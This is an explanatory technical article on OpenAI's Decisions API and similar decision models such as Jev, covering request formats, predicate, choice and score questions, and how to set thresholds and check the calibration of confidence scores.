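# OpenAI's Decisions API and the use of its confidence scores in place of language-model calls

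## What decision models are and how OpenAI came to offer one

A decision model is an AI model that answers questions whose possible answers a developer has fixed in advance. It takes in a text, an image or a database record and returns an answer with a probability for each question, but it doesn't generate text. OpenAI made one available to developers in October 2026 as the Decisions API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The service runs on GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model that developers otherwise use to generate text.

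Decision models answer small questions, such as which team should get a help-desk ticket or whether an email is spam. OpenAI's *Decisions*, the developer guide to the service, lists checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring text and images against a rubric. Developers were already asking ordinary language models such questions, and most of the interest in decision models comes from how awkwardly language models answer them.

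### How a language model answers a small question

A company might want to send each customer ticket to billing, technical support or returns. In an ordinary language-model call, the company's program sends a prompt containing the ticket, the three team names and an instruction to reply with one of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It reads the prompt and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around the model picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until a marker for the end of the reply comes up. The company's program receives the reply as a string of characters and still has to find the team name in it.

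This loop doesn't restrict the model to the three team names. The reply may be "billing", "Billing.", a sentence explaining why the billing team would be best placed to help, or the name of a team that doesn't exist. Many current models, including GPT-6 Luna, are also reasoning models, which can generate intermediate text before they answer, delaying even a one-word label.

### What developers used before

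The simplest fix, which works most of the time, is a stricter prompt ("answer with exactly one word from this list") plus code that strips punctuation, ignores capitalization and returns a default when nothing matches.

A more reliable approach is structured output. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and values that the reply may contain, usually for the data format JSON. Cornelißen (2026), in *Jev*, an article on the German site KIberblick, writes that developers supply the schema, hope the model follows it, parse and validate the reply, and write a branch in case the reply is still nonsense. This is a little unfair to stricter implementations, which guarantee a valid label by blocking every token that would break the schema. But even these generate the reply token by token, and the label comes with no indication of whether the choice was clear or close to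 random.

For that sign, developers could turn to log probabilities. The model has already computed a probability for each candidate token before the software picks one, and some APIs return the logarithm of that number on request. Suppose the log probability of "billing" as the first token of the reply is −0.11. The probability is then e^(−0.11), or about 0.896. If "returns" stands at 0.060 and "technical" at 0.030, the remaining 0.014 belongs to tokens that are not labels at all, and the developer can drop it and rescale:

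P(billing) = 0.896 / (0.896 + 0.060 + 0.030) ≈ 0.91

When a label spans several tokens, its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, because each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. A developer who computes this sum for every label has more or less built a decision model by hand.

This method is imperfect, though, because the figure measures how likely the model is to write a certain word, which is related to how likely the answer is to be right but not the same. If "returns" and "refunds" could both name the same team, the two words split the probability. APIs tend to return only the few most likely alternatives, so an unlikely label may have no figure at all. And if the model reasons before giving the label and concludes "so this is a billing matter", the word "billing" will then have a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

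Even so, people relied on log probabilities, and OpenAI's strongest model of September, GPT-6 Astra, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). After Astra came out on 3 September, a developer whose program contained a rule such as "below 0.8, send the ticket to a person" could not move the program to Astra and keep the rule, because Astra did not return the probability to compare with 0.8.

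The substitutes are poor. Developers can ask the model to state its confidence in its reply, but Almeida (2026) argues in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that models tend to be overconfident and inconsistent when asked for this. Almeida sells the alternative, so he has an interest in making that claim. Developers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, but this multiplies the cost. Astra also rejects custom values for temperature and top_p, the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens, so developers cannot adjust how much the repeated answers vary.

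The loss may be smaller than it looks. Astra's reasoning cannot be turned off, so its labels would always have come after reasoning text, where log probabilities are least informative. The changelog also lists the restriction only for Astra, and the 22 September entry for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, does not mention it.

Trained classifiers are the oldest method of the lot. Someone collects past tickets, marks each with the team that should have received it, and trains a model on the pairs, often a small one. For a new ticket the classifier computes a raw score z for each team and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, commonly with the softmax function:

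P(team k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3))

Like a classifier, a decision model makes one pass and gives a number to each answer in a fixed set, so the form of its output is not new. But a classifier cannot handle a question it was not trained on. If the company adds a fourth team, someone has to label examples for it and train the classifier again. With a decision model, the developer adds the fourth option to the request in ordinary words, as in a prompt to a language model.

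### Scoring in place of writing

The makers of decision models describe the mechanism in similar terms. Almeida says that language models sample one token at a time, each depending on the last, while his company's model, Jev, produces all its outputs in parallel in a single query. *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes two Google employees, Min Choi and Felix Yu, who write that Google's model "scores options without token-by-token decoding" and that its response time stays nearly flat between 1 and 100 questions, as one would expect if the questions run in parallel. A language model would take longer with each additional answer it had to write out.

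OpenAI is vaguer about how its own service works. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says the API focuses Luna's intelligence "on questions with bounded answers", which describes the API's purpose but not its mechanism.

The API's reply is very short and contains no sentences for a program to parse. When the developer and blogger Simon Willison sent it a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the photograph contained any mammals, the reply consisted of a type, a name and a probability of 0.0 (Willison, 2026, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*).

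Almeida goes further and writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true only in the sense that the model cannot invent a fourth team or return a paragraph where the program expects a number. It can still send a ticket about a double charge to the returns team and give that choice a probability of 0.97. Cornelißen more accurately writes that the design excludes type errors but hallucinations remain possible.

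Decision models and language models are similar, as a joke program from Jev's first week shows. Kyle Pena's jevchat turns Jev into a chatbot (a terrible one, according to Willison (2026) in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*) by having it repeatedly choose the next symbol in a reply. A language model does much the same at every step, choosing from its whole vocabulary, whereas a decision model chooses once, from options that are meaningful to the program calling it.

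### Jev and the name

The first product of this kind was Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, a startup whose founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the methods that led to ChatGPT. After two years in stealth, the company released Jev in early access with a waiting list. Cornelißen and AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page accompanying a conference talk, date the release to 15 September 2026, but Almeida's announcement is dated the 14th. He credits a new model architecture, the parallel sampler and a training method he calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which aims to produce probabilities that match how often the answers are right.

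AI Engineer also recounts an example from TypeSafe's Allie Laabs of how the work is meant to be divided. Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code determines whether the customer is entitled to one and up to what amount.

Almeida named the category "System One models", echoing System 1, the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement that Daniel Kahneman made famous. Within days of the launch, the designer Maggie Appleton proposed "decision models" instead. Willison preferred her name because it indicates what the models are useful for, namely any task that can be expressed as classification, such as spotting spam, suggesting labels or setting priorities, whereas "System One" refers to human psychology. Appleton's plainer name seems to have largely won, since OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all used "decision" in the names of their later products.

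Deutscher reports that Jev gained a million users within a few days, and that three weeks after the launch TypeSafe raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. By 21 September, Willison could point to a flurry of projects trying to recreate Jev with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One of them, Kev, came in three sizes based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, the largest with 9 billion parameters. A benchmark called JevBench already existed for comparing these projects.

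The copies are relevant to how much of Jev is new. Almeida presents it as the result of a new architecture and two years of research. If outsiders can build a similar interface from an existing language model in under a week, the interface does not depend on that research. The quality of the probabilities might still depend on it, and imitating the interface doesn't show whether it does.

### OpenAI's version

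OpenAI previewed the Decisions API on 29 September at DevDay, its annual developer conference, two weeks after Jev came out. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), a hands-on review for Every, calls it OpenAI's answer to Jev. Shipper thought that five of the more than twenty launches that day mattered, and that this one might prove the biggest. The most visible difference was that OpenAI's service accepts images and Jev does not. *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, also describes the launch as direct competition with Jev. The uses it lists include assigning support tickets to teams and choosing which tool an AI agent should call next. It also describes a setup in which the API advises on cases that a company's existing rules leave unclear, while the rules engine makes the final decision.

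OpenAI may well have started work on the Decisions API before Jev appeared, since two weeks is a short time to build a product from nothing. It already had a suitable base model in GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded Luna's understanding of images. Four days later it presented the Decisions API, whose selling point over Jev was that it accepted images.

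The public beta opened on 6 October. Willison, who had already written a plugin for Jev, had GPT-6 Astra read OpenAI's new documentation and build a matching plugin the same day. He found the two interfaces conceptually very similar, with the same three types of question. Developers who have written a program for one service should therefore be able to try the other without much redesign.

Microsoft released its own decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1, at about the same time. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, reported on 13 October that it was available through Microsoft's Foundry platform and through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Microsoft made it by further training Qwen3.5-9B to score the possible answers in a single pass. Kev used the same model family, which strengthens the impression that a decision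 model can be a language model with a different last stage of training. Microsoft plans to base later versions on its own MAI models and on models from OpenAI.

On 15 October OpenAI connected the Decisions API to GPT-Live, its voice conversation product in which both sides can talk at once. The voice model can call the API itself, or the developer's program can trigger a decision each time a new fragment of the transcript arrives, from either speaker. This lets an app act before the user has finished a sentence. Waiting a second or two for a text reply is tolerable in a chat window but too slow for spoken conversation.

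OpenAI made the Decisions API generally available on 22 October. It says its motive is that applications and agents make many small, simple decisions during a task, and the delays and costs add up at scale. The release let developers reuse cached input across requests, attach images to individual questions, pass in structured data directly and keep processing within the United States or the European Union. OpenAI lists no further change to the API between that date and 5 November.

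Google was the last of the large companies to offer a decision model, launching the Gemini Decisions API on 11 November. Its model, Gemini Decision 1, accepts audio and video as well as text and images. Like the earlier models, it handles yes-no questions, multiple choice and ratings on a scale. Eight weeks after Jev, developers could get probabilities from four companies' decision models.

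## The three kinds of question the API answers

A request to the Decisions API contains material to judge and a list of questions about it. The developer's program sends the request to `POST /v1/decisions`, which is separate from the Responses API, OpenAI's general interface for generating text. Ganglani (2026), in *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial [2026]*, calls the material the evidence and warns developers against treating the service as a chat endpoint.

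The API answers three types of question: whether a condition holds (a predicate), which of several listed options fits (a choice), and where something falls on an ordered scale (a score). One request can mix all three.

### One request, field by field

Suppose a customer writes to a lamp shop to say that it charged her twice for one order. The shop wants to know whether the message really reports a double charge, which team should get it and how serious the matter is. This illustrative request uses the field names in Ganglani's sample code:

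```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-luna",
  "input": "Order 58213 is on my card statement twice, 49.90 euros each time. I only bought one lamp. Please send the second payment back.",
  "questions": [
    {
      "name": "duplicate_charge",
      "type": "predicate",
      "instructions": "Does the customer say that the shop took payment more than once for one order?"
    },
    {
      "name": "team",
      "type": "choice",
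      "instructions": "Which team should handle this message?",
      "choices": ["billing", "technical_support", "returns", "none_of_these"]
    },
    {
      "name": "severity",
      "type": "score",
      "instructions": "How badly does the problem affect the customer?",
      "levels": [
        {"label": "low", "description": "A question or annoyance, no money missing"},
        {"label": "medium", "description": "Money missing, but the customer can wait"},
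        {"label": "high", "description": "The customer cannot pay for essentials"}
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

Ganglani published the sample the day after the beta opened, and OpenAI has changed the API since, so anyone copying it should check the names against OpenAI's current reference. The input above is simplified to plain text, whereas Ganglani's code wraps it in a message object.

The `input` field holds the material that all the questions share. Each question has a `name`, a `type` and `instructions`, which hold the question's text. A choice question also needs a list of options, and a score question needs its levels. The program uses the name to find the right answer in the reply. Ganglani recommends keeping names stable, since they end up as labels in dashboards and alerts.

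Ganglani also advises combining questions about the same text into one request. If a message takes 500 tokens and each of six questions takes 40, one request uses 740 tokens, while six separate requests use 3,240. *OpenAI makes four* (2026), hev mind's test of the API on search results, reports token counts that support this. For 30 questions about one list of documents, OpenAI charged for roughly the input it received, while Perplexity's competing decision model charged for the list once per question.

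The reply is an array called `answers`, with one entry per question. The predicate's entry would look like this, if it follows the output that Willison got for his pelican photograph:

```json
{"type": "predicate", "name": "duplicate_charge", "probability": 0.97}
```

With invented figures, the three answers might be:

| Question | Type | Answer | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `duplicate_charge` | predicate | (the probability is the answer) | 0.97 that the condition holds |
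| `team` | choice | billing | billing 0.88, returns 0.09, none_of_these 0.02, technical_support 0.01 |
| `severity` | score | medium | low 0.10, medium 0.75, high 0.15 |

Only the predicate and choice rows of the table are based on what users of the API have shown. Ganglani says answers to all three types of question come with probabilities, but a score could come with one probability per level, as in the table, or with a single number for its position on the scale. Developers should check OpenAI's reference before writing code that depends on the score format.

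### Predicates

A predicate returns one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the condition is true. Willison's output has no separate confidence field, and a yes-or-no question doesn't need one. A probability near 1 is a confident yes and a probability near 0 is a confident no, so the model's confidence in whichever answer is likelier is

confidence = max(p, 1 − p)

A double-charge probability of 0.97 gives a confidence of 0.97, and a probability of 0.04 gives 0.96. A program that treats low probabilities as "unsure" will therefore send many clear cases to a person.

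The 0.0 Willison got when he asked about mammals is probably rounded, since the usual formulas for turning a model's raw scores into probabilities never produce exactly zero. The rounding is harmless unless a program takes logarithms of the probabilities or divides by them.

A predicate needs precise wording because the probability applies to the condition as written. "Is there a problem with the payment?" covers double charges, wrong amounts, declined cards and currency fees, so a high probability doesn't identify which problem occurred. Hev mind notes that a predicate has no separate field for what counts as true or false, so these criteria go in the instructions. The shop might add: "False if one of the two entries is a pending authorization that the shop has not collected." Banks often show such entries, and customers often mistake them for a second charge.

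Even a well-worded predicate concerns only the material in the request. A probability of 0.97 here means that the customer almost certainly *reports* a double charge. Ordinary code can check the shop's payment records to find out whether it took the money twice.

Predicates suit filters and flags, such as "Does this photo show a crack or dent in the casing?" for a warehouse that photographs returned goods. They also suit cases where several things may be true at once. If a customer writes about both a billing problem and a broken lamp, two predicates can both return high probabilities. A choice between "billing" and "returns" would have to divide its probability between the two teams, and an even split would look like uncertainty even if the model had interpreted the message correctly.

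### Choices

A choice returns a probability for every option on the developer's list. In the example, billing gets 0.88 and the other three options share the remaining 0.12. The top option's probability can serve as a confidence score, but it doesn't show how the rest is distributed. If billing gets 0.50 and returns gets 0.48, the right team is probably one of those two, but the scores barely favor either. If the other three options get about 0.17 each instead, no single alternative to billing stands out, and a developer might want to handle that case differently.

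Developers can often phrase the same task as either one choice question or many predicates, and the phrasing can change the results. Hev mind had the API reorder the top 30 results of a keyword search by relevance. One version asked 30 predicates in a single request, one on each document's relevance, and another asked one choice question with the 30 documents as options. Hev mind scored each order with nDCG@10, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten. On 300 queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the choice question scored 0.751 and the predicates 0.681, barely above the original keyword order's 0.667. The choice question also used fewer input tokens.

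This result may not generalize, since on NFCorpus, a collection of medical questions, the predicates did slightly better than the choice, and neither clearly improved on the keyword order. But it makes sense that a choice would do well at ranking, which only requires comparing documents with each other. Checking a photo for damage is different, because whether it shows a crack doesn't depend on the other photos.

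#### Wording the options

The most important option to add is usually "none of these". The probabilities in a choice are shares of a fixed total, so without it a message that fits no team still has to go somewhere. Suppose someone sends the lamp shop a job application. The model's raw scores might be −3 for billing, −2 for technical support and −4 for returns, all of them poor. The softmax function then gives

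P(technical support) = e^(−2) / (e^(−3) + e^(−2) + e^(−4)) ≈ 0.67

This would look like a moderately confident decision to send a job application to technical support. If the list includes "none of these" with a raw score of 1, that option gets 0.93 of the total and technical support falls to 0.05. OpenAI may not use softmax, but any method that makes the options share a total has the same problem. Ganglani's sample includes an "other" option for support tickets, which serves the same purpose as "none of these".

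"Not enough information" is a better option than "none of these" when the input is too unclear to judge, as with a blurry photograph or a vague message. A message that reads only "it happened again!!" may well belong to billing, but nobody could know that from the text. The "not enough information" option allows the program to ask the customer for details instead of forwarding the ticket to a general inbox.

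Overlapping options can split the probability, just as synonyms do with log probabilities. A shop that lists both "billing" and "refunds" could drop one, or it could add a rule to the instructions: "Choose billing for any dispute about a payment, even if the customer asks for money back." The options in Ganglani's sample are labels without descriptions, so the instructions have to explain anything the labels don't, such as the meaning of an internal code like "T2".

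Finally, a choice question can return no answer. Hev mind reports that during the beta the API refused to answer some choice questions. Developers who move to the API to get rid of their code for handling unusable replies will still need code to handle missing answers.

### Scores

A score is a question about degree. The developer describes an ordered set of levels, and the API answers with a position among them. Scores are suited to rating the severity of a complaint, the quality of a photograph or how well a reply follows a company's style guide.

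How well a rating works depends mostly on how its levels are described. A description like "money missing, but the customer can wait" can be checked against the text, whereas "somewhat serious" and "very serious" leave the boundary between them to the model. In Ganglani's sample, which rates a complaint about a cracked screen, the top level is "Device unusable or safety risk" and the middle one is a device that still works but is impaired. That scale is reasonable to give a model because two people could apply it and mostly agree.

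If the developer has a probability for each level, averaging them gives a position between the levels. With low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the figures in the table give

0.10 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.05

This average is useful for sorting a queue because it distinguishes between tickets that all have "medium" as their most likely level. It can also mislead. A message with 0.475 on low, nothing on medium and 0.525 on high also averages 2.05, but its probability is split almost evenly between a trivial complaint and an urgent one, so a person should probably read it. It therefore matters whether the API returns a probability for every level or only a position on the scale. The average also assumes that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high, which the three descriptions don't guarantee.

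A developer could instead list low, medium and high as the options of a choice question. The labels would still suggest an order, but the request would no longer specify one, and in Ganglani's format the options would lose their descriptions.

### Large requests, images and structured data

A request can contain up to 400 questions, up from 200 in the beta, according to OpenAI's changelog. Most support tickets need only a few. The limit matters more to a marketplace that checks each listing against many rules, with each rule as a predicate and the listing as the shared input.

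Multiplying the probabilities of two answers gives the probability that both are true only if the questions are independent. Suppose the shop wants to act only if the message reports a double charge *and* belongs to billing. These questions aren't independent, so multiplying 0.97 by 0.88 to get 0.85 isn't valid. If both figures are accurate, the probability that both things are true is between 0.97 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.85 and 0.88. The range is narrow here, but for two answers at 0.70 it runs from 0.40 to 0.70. It's simpler to add a third predicate for the combination.

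A question's instructions can include an image to compare with the input. The warehouse can send its photo of a returned lamp as the input and attach a catalogue photo to the question "Is this the same model as the lamp in the attached picture?" The other questions, about cracks or missing parts, don't need the catalogue photo.

Structured data goes in a field called `input_json`, where the lamp shop can pass an order record with its payments, amounts and dates. This adds little for the double charge, because a few lines of code can count the collected payments on order 58213 with no chance of error. Structured input is more useful for records that mix clean fields with free text, such as an order with three paragraphs of notes from the last agent. Field names are also part of the model's input, so `second_payment_status` will probably work better than `pst2`.

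Prompt caching helps when many requests share the same input. A marketplace with 900 rules would need three requests per listing, and the second and third could reuse the cached listing at a discount.

OpenAI can keep Decisions requests within the United States or the European Union. On 10 November it began running GPT-6 Luna in India, Japan and Australia too. But the announcement in OpenAI's Slovak release notes (*Poznámky k vydaniu*) mentions only text output through the Responses and Chat Completions APIs, so the Decisions API may not be included.

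### Decisions while someone is speaking

In a GPT-Live call, the transcript is still growing when the program sends its questions. OpenAI calls each new piece a delta. Suppose the lamp customer phones instead of writing. The double-charge predicate might return 0.06 after "I'm looking at my card statement", 0.40 after "and you've charged me" and 0.96 after "twice for one lamp" (the figures are invented). The program can then fetch the payment record and may have it ready by the time she finishes her sentence.

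She might also add "no, sorry, that's my other card". An early decision is based on only part of a sentence, so it's safer to use it for steps that are easy to undo, such as looking up a record, and to wait until she has finished before refunding 49.90 euros.

Running the questions on every delta also makes the program read the same words repeatedly. If a call produces 100 deltas of 10 tokens each and the program sends the whole transcript every time, the total is

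10 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50,500 tokens

for a conversation of 1,000 tokens, before counting the questions. At Luna's input price of 10 cents per million tokens, this costs about half a cent, so it's hardly a reason to avoid the method. Sending only the last few sentences would reduce it further, at the risk of cutting off the part that explains them.

The program might also check whether the voice model has promised a refund that only a manager can approve, and correct the promise while the customer is still on the line.

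Letting GPT-Live query the API itself, which OpenAI calls native delegation, takes less code, but the voice model then controls when queries are sent and may miss one that is needed. Triggering the query from the transcript is more dependable for a check that has to happen on every call, such as whether the caller has agreed to a recording.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the scores

OpenAI's changelog names GPT-6 Luna as the model but doesn't explain how the API produces its scores. Willison notes that OpenAI charges Luna's ordinary price for input and nothing for output. These prices fit a model of Luna's size that reads the request and generates no text, but they are weak evidence because a company can set prices however it likes.

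That leaves open whether OpenAI runs the ordinary Luna and reads off the probabilities of the possible answers, much as developers used to do by hand with log probabilities, or trained Luna further for this purpose, as Microsoft did with a Qwen model for its own decision service. It also leaves open what data any further training used, and whether the questions in a request can affect each other's answers.

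Hev mind's search test suggests that the API probably compares the options in a choice directly to some extent, rather than just running a predicate on each one and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the options, so with that simpler design the 30 predicates and the single choice would have ranked the documents in nearly the same way. On SciFact the two rankings scored 0.681 and 0.751, though differences in wording and rounding could account for part of that gap.

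OpenAI may also adjust the probabilities after the model has produced them. A common technique, temperature scaling, divides the raw score by a constant T before converting it into a probability, with T set so that the results match how often the answers turn out to be right on a set of test questions. For a predicate, the raw score behind a probability of 0.97 is

z = ln(0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 3.48

With T = 2 this becomes 1.74, and the probability drops to about 0.85. The ranking of the tickets and every yes-or-no decision at the 0.5 threshold stay the same. But a program that automatically issues refunds above 0.9 would no longer issue this one, even though neither the model nor the message has changed.

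## How the confidence scores are meant to be used

The developer's program compares a probability from the Decisions API with a threshold and acts on the answer without further checks only if the probability is higher. OpenAI's guide tells developers to set thresholds with "labeled examples from your application". A labeled example is a past case whose right answer the developer already knows, such as a ticket that the billing team resolved last month. *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026), a tutorial for the database company VillageSQL, is built around this advice.

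The sentence mentions routing, filtering and review as uses for thresholds but gives no figure such as 0.8 or 0.9. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, which OpenAI can't know, and on how often answers at a given probability are right on the developer's own inputs. OpenAI's announcement of general availability puts building and evaluating a first decision under one heading, which suggests that the company sees testing on known cases as part of the setup.

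### Three numbers that are easy to mix up

The number in a predicate's answer is the probability p that a condition holds, so 0.05 is a confident "no". A rule like "below 0.8, send the ticket to a person" therefore has to use the confidence in the more likely answer, max(p, 1 − p).

In a choice, the number next to the selected option is that option's probability, so a low number indicates doubt and the rule works without changes.

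Some decision models return a confidence score in addition to a probability. Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, illustrates the format of Jev's replies with made-up numbers, giving the chosen option a probability of 0.97 and the answer as a whole a confidence of 0.95. Jev's yes-no answers have no confidence field. A yes-no answer in Levin's sample reply from Google's Gemini Decision 1 has one, and its value equals the probability exactly. The same field name can evidently stand for different quantities.

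A separate score may correct for the number of options, since 0.50 is a coin toss between two options but a clear lead among twenty. One simple way to do this for k options is

confidence = (k × p_top − 1) / (k − 1)

which gives 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. With two options, a probability of 0.90 becomes a confidence of 0.80. A developer who compared that with a threshold of 0.9 would be asking for a probability of 0.95 without knowing it.

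A threshold should apply to the probability that the program's *action* is right, which can be the sum of the probabilities of several answers. In the lamp shop's reply, billing had 0.88 and returns 0.09. If both teams share an inbox, the probability that the ticket belongs there is 0.97. The severity question gave medium 0.75 and high 0.15, so if the shop treats both levels as urgent, the probability that the ticket is urgent is 0.90 (provided the API returns a probability for each level). From here on, p means the probability that the action is right.

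### Acting, escalating and the price of a mistake

The usual pattern is to act when confidence is high and to pass the case to a stronger model or a person when it is low. Box does this with business documents, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). In its advice for a different product, which extracts data from documents, Box also tells developers to give reviewers a way to correct the extracted values. Each correction is a labeled example that can be used later.

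Ganglani recommends a cascade with more steps. Fixed rules handle the cases they can settle, the Decisions API handles the rest, and only cases that remain unclear go to a language model through the Responses API.

The threshold follows from two costs. Let E be the cost of a wrong action and R the cost of a review. If the program acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)E. If it escalates, the cost is R. Acting is the cheaper course when

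(1 − p)E < R

1 − p < R/E

p > 1 − R/E

If a ticket sent to the wrong team costs the shop $20 in wasted work and annoyed customers, and sorting a ticket by hand takes $2 of staff time, the threshold is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. At exactly 0.9, routing the ticket automatically and sorting it by hand both cost $2 on average.

The formula also implies that some decisions are never worth reviewing. A predicate's likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so if both kinds of mistake cost the same, a review can only save money when a mistake costs more than twice as much as the review. Many small decisions, such as suggesting a tag that the user can delete, don't meet that condition, so the program might as well take the likelier answer every time.

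The two mistakes often have different costs. Suppose refunding a double charge that never happened costs $20, filing a real complaint as "other" costs $5 because the customer writes again, and having a person review the case costs $2. If p is the probability that "yes" is correct, the program should accept a "yes" when (1 − p) × $20 is less than $2, which means p is above 0.9. It should accept a "no" when p × $5 is less than $2, which means p is below 0.4, and send the cases in between to a person.

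Ganglani's figures for predicates are harder to reconcile with this. He routes automatically at 0.9 or above and escalates between 0.4 and 0.6, so a probability of 0.75 falls in neither band. The 0.9 and 0.6 cutoffs also imply different costs for a mistake. Acting only at 0.9 or above makes sense if a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, but then 0.75 should go to review too. Ending escalation at 0.6 makes sense if a mistake costs only two and a half times as much. The bands are a reasonable first guess for somebody with no data, and Ganglani does tell readers to validate the probabilities, but the bands aren't a substitute for working out the costs.

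#### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

So far the reviewer has been infallible. If the reviewer gets a share q of the escalated cases wrong, escalation costs R + qE and the threshold becomes

p > 1 − R/E − q

If a person charges $2 and errs on 3% of these tickets, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.87. If the program instead escalates to a stronger model that costs 1 cent and errs on 5%, the price hardly matters and the threshold is about 0.95. When a second opinion is nearly free, it makes sense to ask for one more often, up to the point where it is no better than the first. But the reviewer's error rate, q, has to be measured on the escalated tickets, because these are the hard ones, and a model that is right on 95% of all tickets may do much worse on them.

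Some developers start from a tolerated error rate instead of a cost. *Tuning thresholds*, a documentation page from the vendor LoopDesk, lists typical tolerances of 5 to 10% for internal tagging and under 0.5% for payments and refunds. If the tolerance applies to cases right at the threshold, it equals R/E, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. With $2 reviews, a tolerance of 0.5% therefore implies that a wrong refund costs $400. That is a lot for a shop that sells lamps for 50 euros, which would do better to calculate its own tolerance than to copy one from the page.

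For a tolerance of zero, LoopDesk advises sending every case to a person instead of setting the threshold to 1.0. This is good advice because even answers with a probability of 1.0 can be wrong. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found an error rate of 2.5% among Jev's answers at 1.0.

### Why the rule needs calibration

The cost rule treats 1 − p as the actual frequency of mistakes. That is only correct if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

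P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

Of all the answers marked 0.9, nine in ten should be right. This applies to the group as a whole, not to each ticket. Some tickets marked 0.9 may be trivially easy and others close to hopeless, as long as the average accuracy is 90%.

Suppose that answers marked 0.9 are right only 80% of the time. Each automatic action then costs 0.20 × $20 = $4 in expected errors, against $2 for a review. On 1,000 such tickets, the program costs $2,000 more than having people sort them, though the developer thinks it breaks even. Underconfidence also costs money, but less noticeably. If answers marked 0.85 are right 97% of the time, the shop pays $2 per review to avoid an expected loss of 60 cents.

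A decision model's scores aren't automatically calibrated. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) shows how to build a simple one from an open-weight language model by blocking every token except the option letters. Tahir points out that without further training, its scores share the weakness of log probabilities. OpenAI hasn't explained how it produces its scores, so developers have no grounds for assuming the scores are calibrated on a given task. They also can't reuse a threshold from an old prompt that asked a language model to state its confidence, a figure that *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) calls unvalidated.

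If the scores *are* calibrated, the developer can set the threshold from the costs and predict the error rate on the automatic cases by averaging 1 − p over them, all without labels. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* derives this result and explains its limits. A model that gives every ticket 0.8 and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.9, every ticket would go to a person and the model would save nothing.

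### Checking the scores on labeled cases

The developer checks whether the scores are reliable by running the API on cases with known answers. Many companies already have some, such as a help desk's record of which team resolved each ticket. Levin advises checking that such a record is correct and answers the same question the model is asked. The team that resolved a ticket may just be the one that got it first. Without usable records, someone has to label a sample by hand, and Levin recommends at least 100 to 150 cases for each answer, or more if an answer is rare.

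The next step is to group the answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. The following invented figures describe 1,000 old tickets, grouped by the probability the API assigned to the team it chose.

| Confidence | Tickets | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 400 | 0.98 | 388 | 97% |
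| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.92 | 164 | 82% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 150 | 0.85 | 111 | 74% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 150 | 0.70 | 90 | 60% |
| below 0.60 | 100 | 0.50 | 45 | 45% |

The stated confidence is nearly accurate in the top group and too high in all the others. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the stated confidence, so overconfident groups fall below the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and share correct, weighted by the number of tickets in each group. Here it is about 0.06.

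#### The Brier score

The Brier score sums up the quality of the probabilities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A correct answer at 0.92 adds (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.92² = 0.8464, so confident mistakes raise the score much more. If every ticket in the table has its group's average confidence, the score is 0.136. A model that gave every ticket 0.798, the overall share correct, would score 0.161.

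However, the Brier score combines how well the probabilities match the frequencies with how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. If the shop corrected the confidence in every group to match the share correct, the score would fall only from 0.136 to 0.131, so it barely reflects the overconfidence that would cost the shop money at a threshold of 0.9. The score is a good way to compare two models or two wordings on the same tickets, but it doesn't show whether a particular threshold is safe.

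#### Errors against coverage

For that, the developer can plot the error rate against coverage, the share of cases that the program handles automatically. Lowering the threshold step by step through the invented tickets gives these points, with the cost worked out at $20 per mistake and $2 per review:

| Threshold | Handled automatically | Mistakes | Error rate | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
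| 0.95 | 40% | 12 | 3.0% | $1,440 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 48 | 8.0% | $1,760 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 87 | 11.6% | $2,240 |
| 0.60 | 90% | 147 | 16.3% | $3,140 |
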